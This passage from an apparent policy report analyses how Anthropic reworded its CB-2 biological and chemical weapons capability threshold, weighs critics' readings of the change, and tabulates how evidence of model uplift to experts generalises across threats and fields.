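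In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls the new wording "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It believes its reasons for placing past models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. But in its policy's list of changes, Anthropic writes that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold.

Critics think "revises" is the right word. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, describes the new threshold as "strictly harder" to cross and the change as a weakening of Anthropic's policy. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also concludes that Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross. Both are right that the model must now provide more help, but the new threshold isn't strictly harder to cross, because Anthropic also lowered the required damage. A model that could replace a specialist for weapons on the scale of COVID-19,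 but not for anything far worse, would cross only the new threshold.

The change in wording may have mattered within weeks. In its June system card, Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could give expert teams help that sounds very much like the significant help the old wording required. Mythos 5 might have crossed the old threshold, but only if this help extended to weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. Anthropic's claim that the old and new wordings lead to the same result was about earlier models.

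Success under the new wording should also carry over more easily from one team to another than success under the old one. Under the old wording, a team could bring its own experts, and a model could cross the threshold by making them more effective. That result would have been evidence about the model and those experts together, and a team with weaker experts might not have matched it. Under the new wording, the model itself has to supply what the specialist would have contributed, so other well-resourced teams could get the same contribution from it.

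The ability to help create one threat would not necessarily carry over to another, because experts specialise. A model that can replace a leading expert on one class of agent may be unable to replace an expert on another, which fits Anthropic's uneven verdict on Mythos 5.

The new wording also leaves out the most dangerous case, a team that already includes a world-leading specialist. Such a team doesn't need a model to replace that specialist, so a model could make the team much faster and still fall short of CB-2. Anthropic says it concentrates on teams that are realistic for threat actors, and with perhaps a few hundred such specialists in the world, very few are likely to want to make a weapon. But it acknowledges in the Opus 4.8 card that it is uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have expertise. OpenAI's Critical threshold might cover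 a team with such a specialist, depending on whether "enable" includes helping experts do faster what they could already do.

Zvi doubts that the need for a world-leading specialist is the decisive barrier. He thinks many barriers together protect against novel weapons, and that a well-funded state would have a chance with only second-tier virologists. The Soviet programme's organisational failures partly support his view. If he is right, dedication and resources could make up for the lack of a top specialist, and a model might greatly increase a team's chances by lowering several other barriers, without replacing any expert.

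Anthropic did not test how much Opus 4.8 helps experts. It used only automated tests because the model was generally weaker than Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had already placed below the CB-2 threshold. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Opus 4.8 did better on two of the tests and that the threshold had since changed. The comparison is also doubtful because, if success depends on the combination of expert and model, a model that scores lower on its own could still help some experts more.

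The assumption of a dedicated expert affects the three inferences from the start of the report differently. In the middle column, the user is an expert who makes one attempt at each threat:

| Inference | An expert who makes one attempt | A dedicated expert |
|---|---|---|
| From one novel threat to another of the same kind | Strong if success depends on ability, weak if it was mostly luck | Strong within the expert's speciality, but a first success after many unreported failures adds little |
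| From a weak threat to a severe one | A leading indicator, but not a reliable predictor | The severe threat is more probable with or without a weak success, so the success adds less; it remains out of reach if it needs an ability that the expert and the model both lack |
| From one field to another | Weak, because only the model's general ability and some of the expert's skills carry over | Still weak for a single specialist, but stronger for a team that can recruit experts in the second field |
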